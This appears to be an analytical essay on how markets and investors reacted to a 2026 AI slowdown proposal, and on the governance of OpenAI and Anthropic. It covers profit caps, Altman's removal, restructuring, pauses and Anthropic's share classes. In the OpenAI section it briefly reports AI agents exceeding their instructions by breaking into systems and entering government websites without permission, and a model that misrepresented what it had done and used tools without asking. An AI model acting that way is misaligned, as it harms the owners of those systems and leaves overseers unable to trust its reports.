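The chip index rose 1.3% on the day Coxon resigned (楚楚, 2026, *美股全线收跌，芯片股逆势走强，油价升至数周高位，金价回落*) and was up 2.4% on Friday afternoon (Randewich and Lakshmi, 2026, *Wall Street rallies as strong inflation data cements rate-hike bets*). 新浪财经 (2026) puts its gain for the week, which had only four trading days, at 0.6%. These figures imply that it lost about 3% over Wednesday and Thursday. The estimate is rough because Friday's figure isn't a closing value and 新浪财经's weekly figure for the S&P 500 differs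 from that of Reuters.

| Trading days | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Chip index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 and 10 September | −1.1% | −1.3% | about −3% |
| 11 September | +0.9% | +1.0% | about +2.4% |
| 14 September | −0.5% | −0.6% | −5.9% |

Chip shares fell in the two days after Coxon's resignation, but they soon recovered most of the loss, and journalists gave other reasons for the fall. On Wednesday, 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.4% as Tech Leads a Broad Market Retreat* (2026) blamed the prospect of higher interest rates. On Thursday, The Standard's *S&P 500 ends down as Treasury yields rise* (2026) blamed inflation, oil and bond yields. Neither mentioned Coxon. By Monday, Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) listed his resignation among the reasons for concern about AI. Reporters have to explain each day's prices within hours,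 so their explanations are weak evidence of what traders were thinking.

A rough calculation shows how much the extinction warning could have moved prices. Suppose three-quarters of a share's value comes from payments due more than ten years from now. If investors had ignored the risk of extinction and then adopted Hubinger's 10% estimate, the later payments would be worth 10% less and the earlier ones about 5% less on average, so the share would fall by nearly 9%. The S&P 500 lost 0.2% between Tuesday's close and Friday's, so investors didn't make such a change.

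Investors may have thought Hubinger was wrong, or never have considered what his estimate would mean for the value of a share. They may also have heard such estimates before and already allowed for them. An investor who raised her estimate from 9% to 10% would value the share only about 1% lower, and nobody could detect a change that small in a week of war and inflation news.

Bond yields rose, as they would if investors feared extinction. The ten-year Treasury yield was 4.80% on the day Coxon resigned and 5.04% a week later, its highest since 2007, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Fed begins policy meeting* (2026). But higher inflation and an expected rise in interest rates would have pushed yields up anyway.

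### How long the falls lasted

Prices stopped falling within days. On Wednesday 16 September, chip shares rose 0.6%, which The Business Times' *US stocks* called their first decisive gain since the executives' call for a slowdown. WAM's *US stocks close higher, boosted by tech gains* (2026) gives the Nasdaq's Thursday close as 26,410.50, which was above its level before the essay. The following Monday, the Nasdaq closed at a record high and the chip index rose 4.3%. Reuters' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reports that investors pointed to signs that AI spending was still growing despite the warnings.

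Readers can follow the chip index into October by combining the level that 每日经济新闻 reported on 14 September with the levels in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026).

| Close | Chip index | Change since 11 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 September | about 11,820 | – |
| 14 September | about 11,130 | −5.9% |
| 9 October | at least 12,500 | +6% or more |
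| 16 October | about 11,140 | −5.8% |
| 19 October | 11,316 | −4.3% |

The index recovered completely after the essay and then fell again, so that on 16 October it was almost where it had been on 14 September. The similar levels on those two dates therefore don't show that the essay did lasting damage. Asianet Newsable's *SOXX Heads For 7th Straight Losing Session* attributes the October fall to inflation, competition from Chinese memory makers, a warning from the International Monetary Fund about disappointing returns on AI, and a remark by Hock Tan, the head of Broadcom, that a shortage of capital could become the biggest limit on AI's expansion. A month earlier, when asked whether the safety debate had changed his outlook for AI chips, Tan had replied, "No, not in the least."

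Chip shares were even lower by mid-November. The wider market held up better at first. The S&P 500 closed at 7,718.94 on 14 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq See Worst Day In Over Two Months*. That was still above its level before the essay.

### Fear of lower spending

The most natural explanation for Monday's prices is that investors expected AI companies to buy fewer chips. Mint's *US market crash* describes a concern that slower development would weaken corporate spending and make it harder for AI suppliers to meet profit forecasts. Shares in software companies rose, whereas fear of extinction would have lowered them along with the price of anything else that pays out over many years. ServiceNow had lost more than 5% on 8 September as investors worried that AI would replace some kinds of business software. The following Monday it was among the biggest gainers,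 which makes sense if investors had concluded that AI would improve more slowly.

Alphabet and Meta were each up about 2% on Monday morning, although both develop frontier models. Both also spend heavily on computing, so a slower race could save them money. Amazon, which rents computers to other developers, was down about 1%. These differences fit the explanation that investors expected less spending on computing, but they are morning prices, and each company had other news that could have affected its shares.

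Security shares probably rose for a different reason. dpa-AFX reports that Amodei feared a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The world could recover from such an attack, however severe, and frightened businesses would pay CrowdStrike to protect them. George Kurtz, who runs the company, said the danger would remain even if development slowed, because existing models were already capable of dangerous behaviour. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but CrowdStrike's share price suggests that investors agreed with him. They seem to have taken seriously at least this danger in Amodei's warning, from which a listed company could profit.

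Slower development need not mean lower spending. The Israeli news site ynet points out that companies need computers both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. If Anthropic trained its next model more slowly while its customers used the current one more, it might still buy as many chips. Chip orders would therefore be the best test of whether chip shares fell because investors feared lower spending. On 15 September Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst, said he saw no sign of slowing orders and raised his forecast for the chip market in 2030 from $2.7 trillion to $3.2 trillion. Six days later chip shares jumped on signs of continued spending, which is consistent with that explanation.

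### Overreaction or a small chance of a large loss

Gene Munster, managing partner of Deepwater Asset Management, thought the market had overreacted. He noted that several major AI stocks had fallen 4% to 8%, and compared the proposed slowdown to driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200. He expected competition between companies, and between the United States and China, to prevent a larger slowdown, and called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Ives called the debate "noise" that would hardly change the roughly $5 trillion he expected companies to spend on AI over the next few years. Both men were already optimistic about AI shares.

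The fall wasn't necessarily an overreaction, even if Munster is right that a real slowdown was unlikely. If a slowdown would reduce the value of chip companies by 30%, a 20 percentage point rise in its probability justifies a 6% fall. An investor could think the companies would most likely carry on as before and still sell at Friday's price. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, similarly didn't expect a massive slowdown, but he saw a considerable new risk for chip companies because they could meet expectations only if data centre construction went extremely well.

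The recovery is better evidence for Ives, who had predicted it before the market opened. But a sharp fall in oil prices and a drop in the ten-year yield back below 5% helped most shares on the day of the Nasdaq's record. By then, investors had also seen spending continue for a week. If the risk of a slowdown was real on 14 September and had shrunk by the 21st, both the fall and the recovery were reasonable. To show that investors overreact to such warnings, a researcher would have to study many of them and find that chip shares usually recover even without reassuring news.

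Munster said there was "no way" the companies would slow down measurably. OpenAI had already paused training of its newest model for about two weeks that summer, but a short pause by one company is much easier than a long one by all of them. Munster's view of competition would prove right if the companies kept improving their models as fast as before, and wrong if they made an agreement that outsiders could check and then bought fewer chips.

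### Whether the proposal protects today's leaders

Burry and Sacks questioned the companies' motives. Burry called the proposal "self-serving", arguing that competitors were catching up and a slowdown would help the companies in front. He also said that talk of dangerous AI was useful hype for companies about to sell shares. Sacks said that if Anthropic and OpenAI had dangerous unreleased models, they should slow down themselves, and that demanding their preferred regulations in return would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system". Aidan Gomez compared the proposal to a cartel. He runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, and would have most to lose from rules that favoured larger rivals.

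Burry's two charges imply different market reactions. If the proposal protects the leading companies from competition, it should raise their expected profits even if they buy fewer chips. If it is hype, it should raise investors' estimates of how powerful the models are, which should have lifted chip shares. Chip shares fell, so few people who traded them can have taken the warning mainly as good news about AI's power.

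The first charge is harder to test. Alphabet's morning gain fits it, because Alphabet owns both Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic. But Meta rose about as much, and a rule that protected the leaders should have hurt Meta, which was trying to catch up with them. SoftBank's fall suggests that investors didn't expect the proposal to make OpenAI more profitable. But the fall may also reflect Altman's statement that weekend that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, which means SoftBank must wait longer before it can easily sell some of its stake.

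Sacks's accusation will look right if the companies slow down only after they have got the regulations they want. Altman said on Sunday that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to start, and both companies promised to admit outside evaluators without either. That counts a little against Sacks, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller burden than delaying a model. A company's refusal to slow down alone wouldn't prove bad faith either, since its delay may do little for safety if its rivals don't slow down too.

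### Suppliers in place of developers

None of these prices directly measures the essay's effect on the value of Anthropic or OpenAI. Nvidia's price is a poor substitute, because anything that makes a developer spend less on computing can hurt Nvidia and help the developer. The essay could also have affected the developers through their customers. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the promises to slow down unsettled some startups that depend on the two developers' models.

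Prospective buyers still valued Anthropic highly in early October, so the essay evidently hadn't deterred all of them. We would need the same buyers' estimates from 11 September to tell whether the essay had raised or lowered them. Now that Anthropic is listed, a later warning from its chief executive would directly affect its share price.

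## OpenAI: how investors and the non-profit contested control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit without shareholders. Since 2019 it has taken money from investors while promising that the non-profit would stay in charge. Investors first agreed to a cap on their profits, but later made their funding conditional on removing the cap. In 2026 they kept investing while OpenAI paused training and postponed its stock market listing.

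### The profit cap of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would belong to the non-profit.

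Venture funds depend on rare, enormous successes, so even a cap this high can reduce their expected returns, contrary to what some critics thought. Suppose an investor sees a 2% chance of getting back 500 times her money, a 10% chance of getting back 20 times, and otherwise expects nothing.

| Cap on returns | Expected return, as a multiple of the investment |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.0 |
| 100 times | 4.0 |
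| 10 times | 1.2 |

The 100-fold cap takes away two-thirds of the investor's expected return, although she sees only a one-in-fifty chance of reaching the cap. An investor who saw no chance of a 500-fold return would lose nothing, so the cap cost the most to investors with the highest expectations for AI.

OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. In 2021 Altman said they were in single digits. But in 2023 the press reported a rule change that would raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles about every four years, so an investor still below the cap would reach it only if her stake grew faster than 20% a year.

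The investors also accepted limits on their influence. They signed agreements that put the company's duty to its Charter, a statement of principles about building AGI for everyone's benefit, ahead of their returns, even if they lost everything. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation to avoid a dangerous race, though its investors might then receive nothing.

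Microsoft later invested through an OpenAI subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC. Its operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Like the risk factors in a prospectus, this warning protected the company from disappointed investors, so signing the agreement didn't mean they expected to lose their money. The possibility that money might lose its value needn't have deterred them either, because, like extinction, it would affect anything else they could have bought.

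### What Microsoft had to believe

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology "short of A.G.I." OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had built one. Microsoft's licences would not cover that system or anything after it.

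To sign this agreement, Microsoft had to believe that AGI was fairly distant, or that technology developed before AGI would be very profitable. Suppose the licences earned it $200 million a year until the board declared AGI. If the chance of a declaration was 5% a year, Microsoft could expect about twenty years of income, or $4 billion. If the chance was 25%, it could expect four years, or $800 million, which is less than it had paid. So the more an investor believed OpenAI's forecasts, the less income they could expect from the licences. Microsoft may also have thought it could renegotiate before the clause mattered, and it eventually did renegotiate.

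OpenAI's plan depended on licensing early products to pay for AGI without giving Microsoft power over it. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune that the company could refuse to license any technology if licensing it went against the mission. But a company that depends on one partner for money and computers may find it hard to refuse.

The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. The press reported in 2024 that the two companies had since agreed to define AGI financially, as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. This definition is easier to apply than one based on intelligence, but it meant that a system could outperform most workers and still not count as AGI if competition kept its price low.

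### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three directors had left earlier that year, leaving six, so four votes were enough. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner voted to remove him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the removal only minutes before the public did.

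Investors had no vote, and since they had agreed that the mission came first, they would have found it hard to sue over lost profits. But they could still influence what happened next, because OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers and still needed much of the money Microsoft had promised. The venture firm Thrive Capital was also about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and employees had reason to fear that the sale would collapse without Altman.

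Several investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. The board refused and on Sunday night appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. On Tuesday night the board agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

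This order of events suggests that investors did not reverse the decision by themselves. Their pressure failed over the weekend, and the board gave way only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. The board had the power to replace a chief executive but needed the people who built OpenAI's models to run the company.

The employees probably decided the outcome, but investors made their threat to leave more credible. Their letter said Microsoft had assured them of jobs, so they could leave together without losing their salaries or access to computing power. Without that offer, they might still have followed Altman to a new company, but at greater risk. Many also stood to gain from the sale to Thrive. Some may have signed out of loyalty or because the board had explained so little, and Toner later said that employees had been led to believe the company would fall apart unless Altman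 returned.

A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the events of November 2023 show how much power investors had when the board acted against their interests, but not that investors overruled a decision about safety.

### Funding that depended on restructuring

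Investors used the next two funding rounds to change OpenAI's rules. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert its for-profit arm into a more conventional company within two years.

SoftBank set a tighter deadline in March 2025, when it agreed to arrange up to $40 billion for OpenAI, including about $10 billion from other investors, at a valuation of $300 billion. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by 31 December.

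A low cap would have been a serious obstacle at that price. An investor who bought in at a $300 billion valuation, with returns capped at five times her investment, would stop gaining once OpenAI was worth $1.5 trillion, ignoring dilution. Masayoshi Son's hopes for superintelligence gave SoftBank more reason than most investors to want the cap removed.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its business a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. After discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, it announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and others who opposed the restructuring, objected that the new company's directors would no longer have a duty to put the mission above everything else, even if the non-profit could dismiss them.

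SoftBank's deadline put pressure on OpenAI to reach a deal, which strengthened the position of the attorneys general, who had no such deadline. They could have challenged the restructuring in court, and a delay of a few months would have put $20 billion at risk.

### The settlement of October 2025

The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in late October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring removed the cap, but the foundation kept a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them.

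In a September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain (2026) lists the conditions that the two attorneys general obtained in return. The most important for control are:

- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the foundation's board oversees safety and can require changes, including halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, and at least one other director had to do the same within a year.
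- The company must provide the foundation with staff and resources at no cost.
- The foundation must approve a change of mission or a sale of major assets, and must warn the attorneys general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control.

Investors thus gained the economic rights they wanted but not control of the board. Whether the foundation made a good bargain depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The total of the old caps isn't public, but suppose, for illustration, that they would have entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion and left everything above that to the non-profit.

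| Value of OpenAI | Non-profit's part with the caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $29 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

With these figures, the foundation does better under the settlement if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if it is worth many times that. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would make up some of the difference. Later share issues will reduce its percentage.

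People who expect AI to be just a very successful business can therefore think the foundation did well, while people who expect transformative AI can think it gave away a fortune. thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* discusses an extreme estimate that values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. The old terms would have given Microsoft less than 1% of that and the non-profit the overwhelming majority. The article concedes that nobody can base a valuation on such a projection, but it quotes Altman's earlier remark that if OpenAI captured "all future value in the universe", one group of investors should not own it.

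Microsoft's rights no longer end when OpenAI's board declares AGI. An independent panel of experts must confirm the declaration, and Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. These changes greatly weakened the AGI clause shortly before it might have taken effect. Not For Private Gain cites a 2026 interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

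Ebrahim (2026), an academic at Tufts University, found another change in OpenAI's tax filings. Its stated mission for 2022 included building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A filing from late 2025 leaves out both safety and the phrase about financial return. The omission is suggestive but not conclusive, because the newer wording is almost the same as the mission OpenAI announced in 2019, when investors had just accepted a cap on their returns. The legal conditions are better evidence of what the company must do.

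### Whether the safety committee can resist pressure

Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and its other members are Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write Not For Private Gain's report, worried in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that these four part-time directors might lack the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions of dollars when the company and investors such as Microsoft wanted it released.

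Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony is evidence that the committee has used its power, though the delays may have been short or cost the company little. OpenAI has not published the details.

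Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee had its own staff. Every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the foundation was supposed to supervise. The foundation had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who served only on its own board, and had not done so by September.

The Hugging Face break-in in July raised harder questions about OpenAI's decisions. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity by AI agents with one of its tests on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the break-in. OpenAI's decisions could reflect haste to release a model or a failure to understand what the agents were doing. Nobody has shown that the committee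 knew about the earlier incidents, or that investors had asked for faster work.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI slowed its work twice in the following weeks while it was considering how to raise more money.

| 2026 | Decisions about safety and the listing | Funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | | $122 billion raised at a valuation of $852 billion |
| August | Some training paused for about two weeks; the largest training run restarted on 28 August | |
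| September | Listing postponed; training of the most advanced models paused; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | |
| October | | SoftBank pays another $10 billion; OpenAI seeks new investors |
| November | | About $15 billion raised at a valuation of $1.25 trillion |

The August pause came after the break-in, and after OpenAI judged that its GPT-6 Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The company said it would adopt new safeguards and update its rules for such models. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit for this but points out that the company restarted its largest training run before it published the updated rules.

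In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. It paused training of its most advanced models. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Days later, on the same day that Anthropic released a new model, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more persistent than earlier ones but "didn't quite meet the bar". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model more often misrepresented what it had done and used outside tools without asking.

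Shareholders might also have wanted the delay, because a model that deceives its users and breaks into other people's systems can bring lawsuits and lose customers. A company that cared only about its next funding round, though, might have kept these problems quiet. OpenAI was also facing a Senate hearing, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. It may have acted out of concern for safety, to avoid an accident it could recover from, or to satisfy the authorities, and we can't tell these motives apart from the decision alone.

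### Whether investors pressed for or against the pauses

Neither NPR nor Asianet Newsable mentions investors pressing OpenAI to pause or to carry on. Not For Private Gain doesn't either, although publicising an investor's attempt to overrule the safety committee would have helped its case. These omissions are only weak evidence that no investor tried, because large investors can phone Altman, and such calls rarely become public unless someone leaks them or a court orders their disclosure.

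The chief executives of two large shareholders spoke publicly about safety. The Indian Express reports that Nadella supported "broader efforts to develop the mechanisms to make this more than just talk". Days earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had suggested that AI companies emphasised security dangers because they planned to sell security products. Nvidia also earns money when developers train larger models. Both men were talking about the industry, and neither asked OpenAI to continue or end its own pause.

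Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes Altman as saying "we don't feel pressure on that". He was talking about the share offering, before the September pause began, so the remark doesn't show that investors put no pressure on him over training. A chief executive would also be likely to say this whether or not he felt pressure.

SoftBank had the most to lose from a long delay. *SoftBank Quartalszahlen*, a German article on SoftBank's results, reports that the company had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI by 1 October and owned about 13% of it. The September pause didn't stop the last $10 billion, which arrived within days. SoftBank had agreed to the investment months before, so the payment doesn't show that it approved of the pause.

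SoftBank's shares had fallen by more than half since June, and the cost of insuring its debt had reached its highest level in years, Lee reports in *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*. An investor in that position would want OpenAI to grow quickly and go public soon. It would also lose heavily if an accident damaged OpenAI, so a pause could either serve or harm its interests.

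### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026. On 11 September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, saying that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". In the same interview, he called it unacceptable to take a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*.

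Safety can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was considering the delay before the July break-in. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Business Today's *2026 public debut* adds that SpaceX's shares had recently dropped sharply, which made it a poor time to list. In August, before Altman gave safety as the reason, finance chief Sarah Friar told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date. The summer's incidents may have led OpenAI to commit to a delay that was already likely.

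OpenAI's investors didn't all want it to list soon. A delay meant early investors would have to wait longer to sell easily, and SoftBank's shares fell when the possible delay became known in June. But Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) explains that investors who can buy private shares often prefer companies to list later, because they hope to own more of the growth before the public can buy. Staying private also lets the company avoid constant reporting to public shareholders. So the postponed listing doesn't show that OpenAI defied its investors.

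OpenAI could wait because it had already raised so much. Friar said the March round "gives us flexibility". But the company still needed more money. Interfax-Ukraine reports that third-quarter revenue rose about 50% to $10 billion, but the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. At that rate, $15 billion would cover losses for about four months.

### The smaller funding round

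The new round was meant to fund OpenAI until a public listing in 2027. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, a Bloomberg story. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, a Reuters story, puts the original valuation at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI then lowered its target to $15–20 billion and had raised $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The funding therefore closed, but it might still grow, since one of Bloomberg's sources had expected up to $20 billion.

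If the pauses had frightened investors, OpenAI's valuation should have fallen by more than its competitors'. It was 11% below the $1.4 trillion OpenAI had sought. NDTV reports that prospective buyers had meanwhile cut their estimates for Anthropic from $1.5 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion, a fall of 13–20%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's fall is measured from the valuation it first requested and Anthropic's from buyers' estimates, but it gives no sign that investors punished OpenAI in particular. Bloomberg attributed the smaller round to a fall in AI shares, worries about spending on data centres, and fears that the US midterm elections would make data centres harder to build.

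The investors knew about both pauses and the shelved model, and they still invested at a valuation 47% higher than in March. One of them was Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder had written that slowing AI would cause deaths. The firm may have disliked the pauses but expected them to end soon. It may also have decided that they mattered less than OpenAI's growing revenue.

The listing planned for 2027 could change the balance of power again. The foundation's right to choose directors depends on its special shares, and the safety committee's right to block a release depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that both rights will survive the offering. If they do, the company will have to disclose in its prospectus how far the foundation can act against shareholders' financial interests, and buyers can decide how much less, if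 anything, to pay for the shares.

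## Anthropic: insulating directors from shareholders, then selling shares to the public

After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers spent the weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he told them all that it couldn't. Anthropic's seven founders had worked at OpenAI and set up their own company so that it wouldn't need to cut corners for profit. In November 2026 they sold shares to the public on terms that don't let buyers elect or remove any director against the founders' wishes.

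### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of shares, three of which give their holders only votes and no claim on profits. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters story, describe most of the terms in the table. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, explains when Class E ends.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends |
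| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | Does not convert into another class |
| N | Strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No | No fixed date |
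| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No | Winds down once two or fewer founders or their successors remain |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few special matters | No | Ends with Class F |

The general vote covers shareholders' proposals and the election of some directors. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to cast all 50.1%. Financial Express also lists the founders' Class A holdings, which come to about 1.7 billion shares including options. At the offering price of $83, these were worth about $141 billion, or roughly 9% of the company. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, but the remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion to each of them.

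Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic anticipates a "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world, and he expects the founders' share to last until well after it. An investor who agrees with these forecasts should treat the founders' control as permanent.

### How to replace a director

The Straits Times reports that the trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the board's seven directors. Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board; and someone the company had not yet named. But DT Next's *Corporate experiment* cites Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, as saying that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. The trust therefore seems to control only three seats alone.

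That fourth seat matters most because four directors are a majority of the seven-member board. Fried says the change "watered down" the trust's authority, though he doesn't think it fundamentally altered how the company is governed.

Even if every outside shareholder wanted Daniela Amodei off the board, their shares would carry at most 49.9% of the vote. The seven founders, including Amodei, would vote among themselves, and if four backed her, Founder LLC would cast its 50.1% in her favour and she would stay.

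Ordinary shareholders have no vote on the trust's directors. The trust can remove a director it elected, but it can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they would have to choose directors willing to remove him. If the other three directors supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree to remove him, so the attempt would fail if the founders' committee kept the fourth off the board. Amodei could also lose his job but remain a director, because the founders' votes decide who gets his seat. However, he might lose his vote in Founder LLC, since a founder can forfeit it by leaving, selling too many shares or being removed for cause.

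Four directors were also enough to remove Altman at OpenAI, but he returned within five days because nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees would face the same danger from Anthropic's staff, but would have less to fear from investors because the company already has the money it needs for several years.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, reports that Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust controls most of its board seats. Controlled companies don't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee. The trust is meant to be independent of the founders, but its power over the board has helped one of them gain a say in who joins it.

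Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. A hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board. Most large American companies have given up this arrangement because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders.

### Whether anyone can overrule the trust

Anthropic formed the trust in 2023 and promised that the trust would eventually elect a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, gives the deadline as September 2027. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Kingston gives only a qualified yes ("Kinda") to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

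The original terms included what Anthropic called a failsafe, which allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Critics complained that the company hadn't published the details. When TIME suggested that Amazon and Google might use this power, Israel replied that they couldn't, because they held no voting shares. Fortune (2026) describes a paper, written before the prospectus became public, that still counted the investors' power of termination as a key difference from OpenAI but judged Anthropic's structure the better of the two.

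Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. The share classes make this plausible. Founder LLC's 50.1% is enough for a simple majority, but the founders would need allies if the rules required two-thirds. Class E gives employees votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and a change to the trust could be one of those matters. But news reports of the filing don't mention a power to overrule the trust or the majority it would require, so his reading is still unconfirmed.

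If he is right, the power to override the trust has moved from outside investors to the people the trust is supposed to supervise. That would be welcome to someone who mainly feared pressure from Amazon or fund managers, but not to someone who feared that the founders might change their minds about safety. Employees could refuse to join the founders in overriding the trust, and those who have pledged most of their shares have less to gain personally from a higher share price.

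The trust isn't fully separate from the company even in ordinary times. Trustees choose new members in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them. The other trustees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The same could be said of the board's safety and risk committee, which consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Members of both bodies can take technical advice, but they may depend on the company's staff to tell them when they need it.

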